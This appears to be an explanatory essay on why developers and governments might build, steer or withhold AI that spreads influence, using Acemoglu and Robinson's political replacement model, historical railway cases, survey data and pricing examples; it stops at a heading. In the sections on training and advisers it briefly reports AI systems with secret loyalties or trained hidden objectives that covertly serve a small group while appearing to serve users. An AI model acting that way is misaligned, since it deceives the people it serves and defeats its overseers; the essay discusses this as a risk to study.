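# Why powerful actors might build or withhold AI that redistributes influence and resources

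## What it means for AI to equalise influence, and who decides whether it does

Artificial intelligence (AI) can spread wealth and power more widely or concentrate them in fewer hands. A cheap legal chatbot gives a tenant some of the advice that a landlord already pays for, while a system that reads every message in a country strengthens whoever runs the police. An AI system is equalising if its design or terms of use shift influence or resources towards people who have less of them, and concentrating if they shift either towards people who already have more. The technology alone rarely determines which, since the same model can do either depending on who may use it, for what and at what price. A small set of powerful actors largely sets those terms: the developers, investors and governments that can decide whether an advanced system gets built and who may use it. Most of them already have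 a great deal of influence and wealth, so they may have something to lose from an equalising system.

Influence is the ability to change what other people do, or what a group collectively decides. Resources are money and the things that earn it, such as land, chips and data. Having one can help someone gain the other, but doesn't guarantee it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between states, firms, people and AI, separates economic power from epistemic power (over what passes for fact), narrative power (over how people read the facts) and physical power (force, or the threat of it). These distinctions matter because a person can gain one kind of power while losing another. For example, if someone's income doubles but a single company's assistant comes to answer all her questions, she is richer but perhaps less influential.

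### Use, income and control

A developer can share the right to use an AI system, the money it earns, and control over what it does. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, shows that one of these can be shared much more widely than the others. It has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026), so its use is about as widely shared as that of any product.

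The income from ChatGPT goes to far fewer people than use it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation kept 26% of the commercial company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and outside investors held the other 47%, as The American Bazaar reported. Even fewer people control the company, and their control is not proportional to ownership. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints every member of the commercial company's board, and the Foundation's own board has eight members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft appoints nobody, although it had a slightly larger stake than the Foundation. People who use ChatGPT every week can draft letters with it, but they receive no dividend and have no vote on what the model refuses to do or who gets the next version first.

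The OpenAI Foundation could in time pass on much of its income. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and counted the Foundation among the best-resourced philanthropies ever. At the end of 2025 it held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The gap is weak evidence of what the Foundation will eventually give, because shares are not cash and the reorganisation was two months old. The size of the stake is also disputed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* includes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. A larger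 stake would give the Foundation more to spend, but it would not give the people who receive its grants any more say.

The word "distributed" tends to obscure these differences. In June 2026, as OpenAI announced a confidential filing for a stock-market listing, Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). A listing would let more people buy a share of OpenAI's income, but it would give them little control if the Foundation keeps its right to appoint the board. Users who buy no shares would gain nothing from the listing.

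### Four forms of equalising AI

The most familiar way for AI to equalise influence is through cheap access for the general public. People who never had a tutor, a lawyer or an analyst gain more from a passable one than people who already employed several. But two people with access to the same model may get very different amounts of work from it, because one of them may run ten thousand copies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, the researcher Rose Hadshar said she expects rich people to have much more computing power and to turn their money into AI labour more efficiently than others can.

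A developer can also widen access by releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Users then no longer depend on the developer's price or permission, but they still need hardware, which is expensive for a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues more generally that making information public can create openings for power to concentrate, and it favours collective bargaining instead.

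Another form is an AI agent that loyally carries out tasks for the weaker party in a dealing, such as a patient facing an insurer or a small supplier facing a supermarket chain. This equalises influence only if the agent is actually loyal to that party. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) warns of AI advisers that subtly favour the company that built them, either because the company trained them to or because nobody thought carefully about how training might skew them.

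Broad ownership of AI systems, through a cooperative or a fund that holds shares for all citizens, for example, spreads the income they produce. It spreads control only if the owners also get votes, and the OpenAI case shows how easily a founding document can separate voting rights from ownership.

The last form is a system that gathers and weighs the preferences of a whole population, then uses them to inform a decision, such as how to set a city's budget or what rules the AI itself should follow. Hadshar's profile mentions that AI could make much more direct democracy workable in this way. Of the four forms, this one shares control most directly, so it probably requires those who now have control to give up the most. It still leaves a good deal of power with whoever picks the questions and decides whether the answers are binding.

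### Withholding, and who is in a position to do it

A powerful actor can withhold AI to varying degrees. It can decline to build a system, or build one and keep it internal, so that only its own staff benefit. It can release the model only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Or it can sell everyone a weaker version and keep the strong one for itself and a few partners.

Outsiders will find a weaker public version hardest to notice, because everybody appears to have access. In a fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, by 2032 only people with links to the big AI companies or to the government council that oversees them have the most advanced tools, and other citizens have limited consumer versions. When citizens ask these versions about a merger that would strengthen the companies that made them, they get persuasive arguments in its favour. The profile also notes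 that real companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public.

There can be good reason to restrict access to a model, such as when it could help someone build a biological weapon, and 80,000 Hours accepts that tighter access could be "a very good thing". But if the restriction is badly done, a few executives or officials could become the only people with the strongest capabilities. Outsiders who see only the restriction cannot easily tell whether it prevents misuse or concentrates power.

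The decision is also spread among the companies that supply chips, computing power and capital. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that OpenAI, in a document for investors seen by CNBC, warned of "severe disruptions" if a regional conflict hit its chip supplier, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. A chip maker does not choose what a model will do, but whoever allocates scarce chips affects who can train one. The same document described Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", which gives Microsoft leverage even though it appoints no directors. Nvidia and Amazon were among the investors who put $122 billion into OpenAI's latest round, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Nvidia also designs chips and Amazon rents out computing power, so both have influence beyond their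 investment.

During training, the developer's staff decide what the model aims for and whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. Hadshar's profile describes the worst case as a secret loyalty, where a system appears to behave as intended while it serves one person or a small group. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into models, though so far only basic ones that are easy to detect. Executives and boards then decide on the model's release. Governments can intervene at almost any point, for instance by refusing an export licence for chips or requiring approval before a launch. They can also influence a company's structure. OpenAI completed its reorganisation only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

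An equalising system needs agreement, or at least indifference, at every stage. A refusal at any stage can stop it unless another supplier, funder or country is ready to take over.

### Rents and promises

Two ideas from economics explain much of how actors along this chain behave. The first is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep someone supplying a good, usually earned from a protected position. Suppose a developer would keep offering a model at $10 a month, which covers its costs and a normal return to investors, but charges $30 because no rival has anything comparable. The extra $20 is rent. Open weights or a good competitor would reduce it, so the developer has a motive for withholding that is unrelated to safety. Rents may also become more important. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if labour's share of income shrinks significantly and nobody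 redistributes, most income would come from rents on capital and land, and people who own neither would find it increasingly hard to regain relative influence through hard work.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or too damaging to whoever made it. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a credible commitment about the use of that model, though not its successor, because it cannot recall the copies. A promise of permanently cheap access is less credible because the developer can later raise its prices. A promise of income that gives recipients no control is also weaker than it looks, because the giver can stop paying. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI, but she points out that people who live on handouts depend on the state's good intentions, whereas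 people whose labour the state needs can strike.

### Why concentration might be a catastrophe

Power has long been unequal, but for most of history that inequality has been reversible. People who see AI-driven concentration of power as a possible catastrophe think it might be irreversible. 80,000 Hours starts from the present distribution, in which no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, and argues that AI could upset it in stages. AI workforces would let a small group carry out projects that now need the cooperation of very many people. If AI systems came to do AI research, each improvement might speed up the next and give one developer a large lead. The leaders could then use that lead to gain political power by seizing institutions, growing rich enough to bypass them, or damaging the public's ability to see what is happening and organise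 against it. Hadshar thinks a mixture of the three would be most dangerous.

The claim about permanence depends on entrenchment, which is how hard it is to remove those who hold power. If machines do the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force. AI systems that run a government could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator dies. And if one power dominates the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds more ordinary means, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using a temporary lead to shape regulation that makes the lead last.

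Sources differ in how confidently they predict this concentration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as already under way and nearly impossible to reverse once established, but presents this prediction as if it were a finding. 80,000 Hours is more careful, calling its economic routes "quite speculative" and the outcome far from guaranteed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that someone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The points about strikes, succession and rivals are an attempt to explain why correction would fail, but they depend on a degree of automation that does not yet exist. Wide diffusion is not automatically safe either, since it makes dangerous capabilities harder to monitor, and 80,000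 Hours concedes that a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety.

Specialists take the risk seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the years to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "authoritarian lock-in".

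Power centralization ranked fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The 80 experts who claimed expertise in it estimated an 18% chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval 12% to 25%) if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. For competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between developers or states leads to unsafe systems, the estimate fell from about 17% to 7% between the same two scenarios, which suggests that experts think power centralization is harder to reduce. When all participants could name three top concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

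The 18% figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The category covers unfair distribution of benefits as well as concentrated power, so the figure partly reflects inequality, and five years is too short to show whether any outcome is permanent. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The figure is still decent evidence that the concern is common among people who study AI risk for a living.

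### Whether competition spreads AI anyway

Much of the argument fails if no developer gets far ahead. In a competitive market, a company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals that release theirs, companies learn from each other, and prices fall. Ordinary people then get better and better models even if no company is generous. 80,000 Hours presents this as an objection to its own view. Progress might depend less on expensive initial training and more on the computing power a model uses to work out an answer, which could let many more companies reach the frontier. AI that improves AI might yield only modest gains, so that laggards catch up. And people who have power today, including voters and the press in democracies, will try very hard to stop newcomers from taking it.

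The state of the market only partly supports this view. According to a figure cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developer interfaces in 2025. Three determined rivals can still drive prices down, but if all three adopted a restriction, or a government imposed one on them, most business customers would have no comparable alternative.

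Competition also mainly affects people's use of AI. It gives a company a strong reason to sell access to good models, and some reason to make agents loyal to their users, to the extent that users can recognise loyalty and will pay for it. It gives the company hardly any reason to share profits with customers or let them vote on what the model does.

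## Why those in power block changes that would enrich everyone

Competition gives a company a reason to release useful AI. A government has a reason to allow beneficial changes even without competition, because it taxes the whole economy. Yet several governments in nineteenth-century Europe kept out railways and factories that would have made them richer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, attribute this to the political replacement effect, in which rulers give up the extra income because they fear that a beneficial change will make them easier to remove. A revised version, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), keeps the same model and expands the explanation of why change weakens rulers.

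*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that powerful groups have reason to block a technology when it threatens their political power. An older explanation held that people block technologies that threaten their income, but the paper objects that this has rarely stopped a major change. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, fought mechanisation and failed. A group strong enough to stop a technology could instead allow it and tax the proceeds, so it has little reason to block the technology unless it would also lose the power to tax. This emphasis on power is typical of the two economists' work. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained why they and Simon Johnson had won that year's economics prize, it described a hierarchy in which political institutions influence economic ones, which then affect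 prosperity.

### The ruler's choice, step by step

The model has many citizens, one ruler and an endless supply of possible replacements. Every period runs in the same order:

1. The period starts with a given level of technology, which fixes how much each citizen can produce.
2. The ruler decides whether to adopt an innovation, which costs nothing.
3. Chance settles how costly it would be to replace the ruler.
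4. Citizens keep the ruler or bring in a new one.
5. A new ruler, if there is one, decides whether to innovate.
6. Whoever is now in power sets the tax.

"Innovation" here includes legal reforms as well as new machines. Citizens can switch to work that the ruler cannot tax, which limits how high the tax rate can go, and rulers always set it at that limit. Rulers therefore receive a fixed share of output until they lose power, after which they receive nothing.

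The choice depends on three numbers. Innovation multiplies output by α, so α = 1.1 means 10% more output. The incumbent's advantage, μ, is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has innovated, as a share of output. A ruler who refuses to innovate has an average advantage of γμ, so γ measures how much innovation erodes the advantage. If γ is 1, innovation does not weaken the ruler, and if γ is 2.2, it cuts the advantage by more than half.

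The actual cost of replacement can fall anywhere from half a unit below its average to half a unit above, with equal likelihood. It can even be negative, for instance when a ruler is so incompetent that removal is a gain in itself. Citizens know that any newcomer will innovate at once. They therefore remove a ruler who has innovated only if the cost is below zero, since a newcomer would bring no extra output. They remove a ruler who has refused if the cost is below α − 1, which is the gain they are missing. The chances of survival are then:

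- ½ + μ for a ruler who innovates
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) for a ruler who blocks

Innovation makes office worth α times as much, so the ruler blocks if α(½ + μ) is smaller than ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Rearranging gives the condition for blocking:

γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/μ

The formula holds only while both chances of survival lie between 0 and 1. Outside that range, a ruler's chance of survival stays at 0 or 1, and the two options must be compared directly. The cases below all use invented numbers, with γ = 2.2 and the value of holding office at today's output set to 1.

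| Gain (α) | Advantage (μ) | Survival after innovating | Value of innovating | Survival after blocking, and value of blocking | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.51 | Innovate |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 | Block |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Innovate |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.44 | Innovate |

With μ = 0.05, the ruler has little protection either way, and innovating slightly raises the odds of staying in power. With μ = 0.2, blocking is much safer, and 10% more output does not make up for the added risk of innovating. With μ = 0.5, nobody can remove the ruler, so the ruler innovates to gain the extra output. The formula would wrongly predict blocking in this last case because it would give a ruler who blocks a 150% chance of staying in power.

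For α = 1.1 and γ = 2.2, the ruler blocks whenever μ is between about 0.14 and 0.41. Rulers in this range are secure enough to survive blocking the change but could well lose office if they allowed it. So more political competition does not always help. If a ruler loses some support and μ drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the country stops adopting new technology.

At μ = 0.2, rulers stop blocking once the gain exceeds roughly 14%. A larger gain makes office more valuable. It also gives citizens more reason to remove a ruler who denies them the gain, so the chance of survival after blocking falls to 44% in the last row. In this version of the model, no ruler blocks an innovation that at least doubles output, because a ruler who innovates always has at least an even chance of survival. That limit comes from the assumed spread of replacement costs, so it should not be read as a general law about very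 powerful technologies.

### Why change weakens a ruler

The argument holds only if γ is above 1, meaning that innovation erodes the ruler's hold on power. Otherwise, innovating would raise the ruler's income and please the citizens, so no ruler would block it. Acemoglu and Robinson describe several ways this erosion could happen. For example, new technology may enrich a rival group, which then spends its money on a contest for power, as factory owners did when industry grew.

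Such a change may also shift where unrest arises. Suppose a ruler has 20 battalions and ten regions, two of them restless. The ruler can station ten battalions in each restless region. After an upheaval, nobody knows which regions will rebel, so the ruler has to spread the battalions evenly, two per region. A revolt would then face two battalions instead of ten and be more likely to succeed.

The last route is a selection effect. Rulers hold office because they have beaten their challengers under existing conditions. When conditions change, a ruler whose ability was well above average under the old ones may be ordinary.

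### Why nobody can buy the ruler out

If innovation makes the country as a whole richer, the winners could in principle pay the ruler to accept it. Economists associate this idea with the Coase theorem, under which people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will agree to any change that increases their combined wealth. In the case with μ = 0.2, innovating is worth 0.77 to the ruler and blocking is worth 0.84, and a ruler who innovates has a 30% chance of losing power. A modest pension of about 0.23, paid only if the ruler loses power, would make up the difference.

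But the pension falls due after the ruler has lost the power to collect it. The new ruler gains by keeping the money, and no court can force the new ruler to pay. Paying in advance doesn't work either, because a ruler who is still in office can take the money and block the change anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that there is no credible way to compensate rulers after they lose power, so rulers keep blocking changes that could make everyone better off.

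*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports the claim that commitment matters. Participants reached better collective outcomes when they had more ways to make binding commitments, even when this required redistributing political power. They did not face risks such as exile, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Rulers may trust an institution they still control more than a promise. The British landed aristocracy kept the House of Lords, which protected its interests until after 1906, so it relied less on promises. But such an arrangement compensates the old elite by leaving it some of its power, which limits how far the change can equalise influence.

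### Rents and foreign enemies

So far the ruler's only income is a share of what citizens produce. Acemoglu and Robinson then add a fixed rent that comes with office, such as income from land worked by serfs. This rent makes the ruler more likely to block innovation, because innovation does not increase it and losing office would end it.

A small change to the earlier case illustrates this. With α = 1.15, μ = 0.2 and γ = 2.2, innovating is worth 0.805 to the ruler and blocking 0.79, so the ruler innovates. If office also brings a rent worth half of present tax income, then, counting one period only, innovating is worth 0.70 × (1.15 + 0.5), or about 1.16, and blocking is worth 0.79 × 1.5, or about 1.19, so the ruler blocks.

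A better-educated workforce makes rulers less likely to block new technology, because skilled people produce more with it and so raise its value relative to the rent. That may make the same rulers hesitate to educate people, especially if educated people organise opposition more easily. In this version, blocking need not last forever. Newcomers innovate when they take office, so technology advances slowly with each change of ruler. In some cases output eventually becomes large enough compared with the rent that even established rulers stop resisting, though Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this may take a very long time.

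Foreign enemies also make rulers less likely to block innovation, because a backward country is easier to invade and an invaded ruler loses everything. Suppose the ruler who blocked at α = 1.1 and μ = 0.2 now has a neighbour strong enough to leave only a 50% chance of escaping invasion without innovation. Innovating raises output by 10% and the chance of escape to 55%. Innovating is then worth 0.77 × 0.55, or 0.4235, while blocking is worth 0.84 × 0.50, or 0.42, so the threat is just enough to make the ruler innovate.

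### Railways and revolutions

The main historical evidence is the uneven spread of industry in the nineteenth century. The table combines railway lengths from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper with estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch that they reproduce. His index of industrialisation per head sets Britain in 1900 at 100.

| Country | Railway track in 1850 (km) | Industrialisation per head, 1860 | Industrialisation per head, 1913 | Position of the elite, as Acemoglu and Robinson read it |
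|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9,797 | 64 | 115 | Secure |
| Germany | 5,856 | 15 | 85 | Secure from the 1850s |
| United States | 14,518 | 21 | 126 | Weak, under strong competition |
| Russia | 501 | 8 | 20 | Powerful but afraid of removal |
| Austria-Hungary | 1,357 | 11 | 32 | Powerful but afraid of removal |

Russia's railways were even sparser than the totals suggest, because the country had a vast territory to cover. But the totals do not show why Russia built so little, and a poor country might build few railways even under a willing government.

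The better evidence concerns rulers' motives. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and his officials wanted to keep people on the land because they thought an industrial working class would carry revolutionary ideas. In Russia, Nicholas I allowed only one railway line between 1825 and 1855. Historians quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson say his government feared large numbers of workers in the cities, railways that let them move around, and schools that might breed opposition. The fear was reasonable, since Russia industrialised after losing the Crimean War and the upheaval that followed led to the revolution of 1905.

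In Britain the landed elite also stood to lose money. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected domestic grain, in 1846, and from the 1870s foreign competition pushed down rents and land prices. But the elite did not resist industrialisation, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to its secure hold on politics. It widened the vote gradually, in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and aristocrats remained strong in government into the twentieth century. Many also had money in trade, so they had less to lose from changes on the land. The Prussian landowners, the Junkers, fit this explanation because their attitude changed over time. Before 1848 they opposed factories in the east for fear of socialism, but they relented after forming an alliance with industrialists, and later won tariffs that protected their grain.

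The weak point is how Acemoglu and Robinson assign the model's numbers to countries. Russia's tsar personally appointed every minister, and no policy could go ahead without him, so he could be placed among the most secure rulers in Europe. They place him in the middle, and his resistance to railways may well have influenced that choice. The Crimean War is also open to interpretation, since it could have changed Russian policy by making the monarchy less secure or by revealing a foreign threat. Spain reached only 22 on Bairoch's index in 1913, about as low as Russia, but the 2006 article has no case study of it.

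Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative and ask for proper statistical tests. Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complains more broadly that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once", because some accounts explain the outcome by the buying off of political losers and others by revolution. This is partly unfair to Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which specifies exactly when blocking happens, though that precision is useful only if somebody can measure μ and γ before knowing what the ruler did.

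### What later tests found

*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Patti and Navarra, 2012) comes closest to a direct test. Using data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005, it reports strong support for the prediction that governments facing very strong or very weak competition reform more than those in between. But it studied market-oriented reform, which is quite different from railways and even more different from AI. A pattern across countries also cannot show that fear of removal caused it, although the model predicts this unusual shape and most simpler theories would not.

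*Defying the Juncker Curse*, an analysis of 21 rich countries, concludes that voters tend to reward reforming governments as long as financial markets work well, because such markets bring the benefits of reform sooner. If so, γ may be close to 1 in many rich democracies, and rulers there have little to fear from beneficial change. They might still block it if they wrongly believed that voters would punish them.

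*Navigating the Treacherous Political Economy of Structural Reform* (Furceri, Ostry and colleagues, 2024) documents a marked slowdown in liberalisation since the 1990s in both rich and emerging economies. Frightened incumbents are one possible cause. Another, which the paper also raises, is that the reforms never delivered the promised benefits, in which case α was smaller than advocates claimed and governments had less to gain by continuing.

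The prediction that newcomers innovate has some indirect support. In a summary for Harvard's Kennedy School, Duarte describes research showing that changes of government through elections are a main cause of better national performance. But new governments may do better for other reasons, such as less corruption, so this is only weak evidence for the model.

The evidence as a whole makes it likely that some rulers have blocked beneficial change because they feared being removed from power. It gives much less support to any particular estimate of how often this happens, or of how secure rulers must be before they stop blocking such change.

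### Steering AI instead of stopping it

Real rulers can often choose what kind of innovation to accept, whereas in the basic model they can only accept or refuse it. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's government began to industrialise in a way that protected those in charge. It stripped the great lords of their powers and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close links to the state. It also adopted a constitution on the Prussian model, with an upper house largely reserved for the ruling elite. Prussia had also been selective before the 1850s, showing interest mainly in industry with military uses.

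A similar choice may arise with AI. Acemoglu and Robinson do not discuss it, so what follows is an extension of their model with invented numbers. Suppose a government can adopt one of two versions of an AI system:

- The equalising version gives capable assistants to everyone. It doubles output but leaves the government with only a 50% chance of survival, because opponents can organise, investigate and campaign far more effectively.
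- The concentrating version reserves the strongest capabilities for ministries, the police and a few licensed companies. It multiplies output by only 1.5 but gives the government a 90% chance of survival.

The equalising version is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the government, and the concentrating version is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Refusing both is worth at most 1.0, even if refusal guarantees that the government stays in power. The government therefore adopts the concentrating version. The country grows, but citizens gain less than they would from the equalising version, and the government is harder to remove.

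The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the equalising version offered a survival chance above 67.5%, the government would prefer it. The 90% survival chance under the concentrating version is also hard to achieve, because it has to allow for citizens' anger at missing the better version, so a government would need a firm grip on power. A government with very large fixed rents might still refuse both. Over a single period, refusing both and surviving for certain is worth more than the concentrating version once those rents exceed 3.5 times present tax income, which is conceivable for a state that depends on oil revenue.

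Still, the extension suggests that people who worry about powerful actors and AI should look less for outright bans than for attempts to steer AI toward versions that concentrate power. Steering is also harder to notice. A government that bans AI has to explain why its economy is falling behind, but one that adopts a version that concentrates power can point to real growth, and nobody sees what the alternative would have produced.

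Such a government might share the use of AI more readily than the income from it, and control is the hardest to share. Letting people use an assistant for homework or tax returns poses little threat to anyone's position. Sharing income is riskier if the money reaches an organised rival, as it did with the industrial middle class, and less risky if it is spread thinly across the population.

### Where the comparison with rulers breaks down

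Unlike an ordinary company, the monopolist in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model also governs. Suppose the old product earns 10, a tax on a rival's better product would bring in 15, and general taxation brings in 20. A monopolist who is certain to stay in power will allow the rival, because allowing it yields 35 and blocking it yields 30. But if allowing the rival cuts the chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, blocking is worth 28 on average and allowing only 17.5.

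An ordinary AI developer collects no taxes, so if a better rival takes the market, it loses its 10 in profit and recovers nothing. Lost profits therefore matter more to it than to a ruler. The economist Kenneth Arrow's older replacement effect, in which a monopolist hesitates to innovate because a new product would displace its own profits, fits firms better. A developer can withhold its own model, but it usually needs a government's help to block anyone else's.

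Compensation is also easier between companies. A rival can buy a firm and pay its shareholders in cash, and a court can make the buyer honour the contract. So the difficulty of compensating those who lose power is a weaker explanation for a developer resisting a change that would make everyone richer than it was for the tsar. The explanation becomes stronger if the developer's leaders would lose influence over governments or over the technology's direction, because no court can enforce a promise to let them keep it.

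The model also assumes that the innovation is good for society, so withholding a dangerous system to prevent misuse is not blocking in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, even if it protects the developer's position.

A deeper difficulty is that AI may make rulers harder to replace, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson assume that innovation never makes a ruler more secure. Their case for always innovating rests partly on this assumption, because in their model society gains both from higher output and from rulers who are easier to replace. With AI that monitors every region at once, a ruler would no longer have to spread battalions thinly, and γ in the model would fall below 1. No ruler would block such a system, and the country would gain output but lose some of its ability to correct a bad government. Whether that is a good trade depends on the government, and the formula can't be used to decide it.

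Taken literally, the model also implies, more hopefully, that a ruler whom nobody can remove has no reason to fear the equalising version and would choose it because 2 is more than 1.5. The British aristocracy's tolerance of industry gives this some historical support. But that ruler accepts equalising AI only for the taxes that more productive citizens pay, and would have much less reason to accept it if state-owned machines could produce the same income without those citizens.

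## What developers gain by selling, opening or keeping a model

A developer cannot tax the wider economy as a government can, so its return has to come from the model or from something it sells alongside. Whether it sells, opens or keeps a model depends heavily on an unusual pattern of costs.

### Expensive to build, cheap to share

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost roughly $100 million, and mention speculation that its successor, GPT-5, cost closer to $1 billion. A developer pays for training once, before the model has any customers. Running the finished model, called inference, adds a small cost for each question. Goldstein and Salib guess that inference for all of ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion. That is under $6 for each of 900 million users, a rough estimate because the figures come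 from different years.

If training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $5 a year, a developer with a million users must collect $1,005 from each to break even in the first year. With 100 million users, it needs only $15 from each. Once it has recovered the training cost, every user who pays more than $5 a year adds to its profit. Even developers with no generous motive therefore have a strong commercial reason to let very large numbers of people use their models.

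Selling use in this way leaves control with the developer. The customer sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. The developer can later raise the price, change what the model refuses to do, or cut the customer off. A car maker loses this kind of control once it sells a car. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could coerce people and firms they dislike by denying them the leading models, or by supplying agents that they have secretly weakened, which the victim would struggle to prove.

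Scarce computing capacity weakens the case for selling a model widely, because a chip that is answering users' questions cannot also be training the next model. Suppose an hour on a chip costs the company $2 and is worth $3 when used to serve a free user, $4 when used to serve a subscriber and $6 when used by its own researchers. A company with plenty of chips would serve everyone, but in a shortage it would cut free users first and subscribers next, even though serving either would still cover the cost.

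### Four uses for a finished model

A developer with a new model can sell it to everyone, sell it to a few buyers, keep it for its own staff, or publish the weights.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Where the income comes from | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass sale | Anyone who pays, and often free users | Subscriptions and charges per use | The advantage of being the only user |
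| Exclusive sale | A few firms | High fees from buyers who want an edge | Nearly all other customers |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Products and research made with the model | Sales of the model itself |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Other goods, such as chips or cloud services | Rent on the model, and control of the copies |

In a hypothetical example, a developer that sells a model to 100 million users at $240 a year takes in $24 billion and, at a 50% margin, earns $12 billion. Selling it only to ten banks, at a profit of $2 billion from each, would earn the developer $20 billion. The banks would pay that much because most of their rivals would lack the model, so they could keep the savings it brings and take other banks' business. If every bank had it, competition would force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. Much of the $20 billion would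 therefore come at other banks' expense and add nothing to what the economy produces.

If a rival developer matches the model after four months and sells it to anybody, the banks stop paying for exclusivity. By then, exclusivity has earned a third of $20 billion, or about $6.7 billion, which is less than mass sale would earn. The two options earn the same if the developer's lead lasts 7.2 months.

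This comparison slightly favors mass sale, because the rival would take some mass-market customers too. By month four, mass sale has earned $4 billion. To stay ahead of the $6.7 billion from exclusive sale, the mass-market product must keep at least a third of its usual profit for the rest of the year, which seems likely if people are used to it. A developer could also sell to the banks for four months and then to the public. That beats the $12 billion from a steady year of mass sale only if the late launch earns more than two-thirds of the usual rate, and by then many people may have settled on another assistant.

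Using a model internally can be profitable even when the developer's lead is short. The Big Technology newsletter article *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* says that a developer with a narrow lead may do best to "pull up the ladder" and use its strongest model to build products that competitors can't yet match. A short lead favoured mass sale in the example, but a product can keep earning after rivals have caught up with the model behind it. Suppose a developer gives up $4 billion by withholding its model for four months, and uses the model to build accounting software that earns an extra $2.5 billion a year for two years. The developer ends up $1 billion ahead, as long as customers are slow to leave when somebody copies the software. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it,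 and warns that developers may avoid this by locking in business customers.

A developer can also use its best model for research. If that brings the next model sooner, the developer's lead grows. Extending the lead from four months to eight would raise the income from exclusive sale to $13.3 billion, above the $12 billion from mass sale. So a developer that planned to sell widely could come to prefer exclusivity after some months of private use.

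Holding back the best models would be expensive at first. According to Big Technology, it would probably wipe out the income developers get from other companies that build on their models, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue to show investors. It also reports that Sam Altman has disavowed the idea, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands". The revenue OpenAI would lose is a better reason to believe him than his statement. Separately, developers hold back some models because they consider them dangerous.

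### Why a company would give a model away

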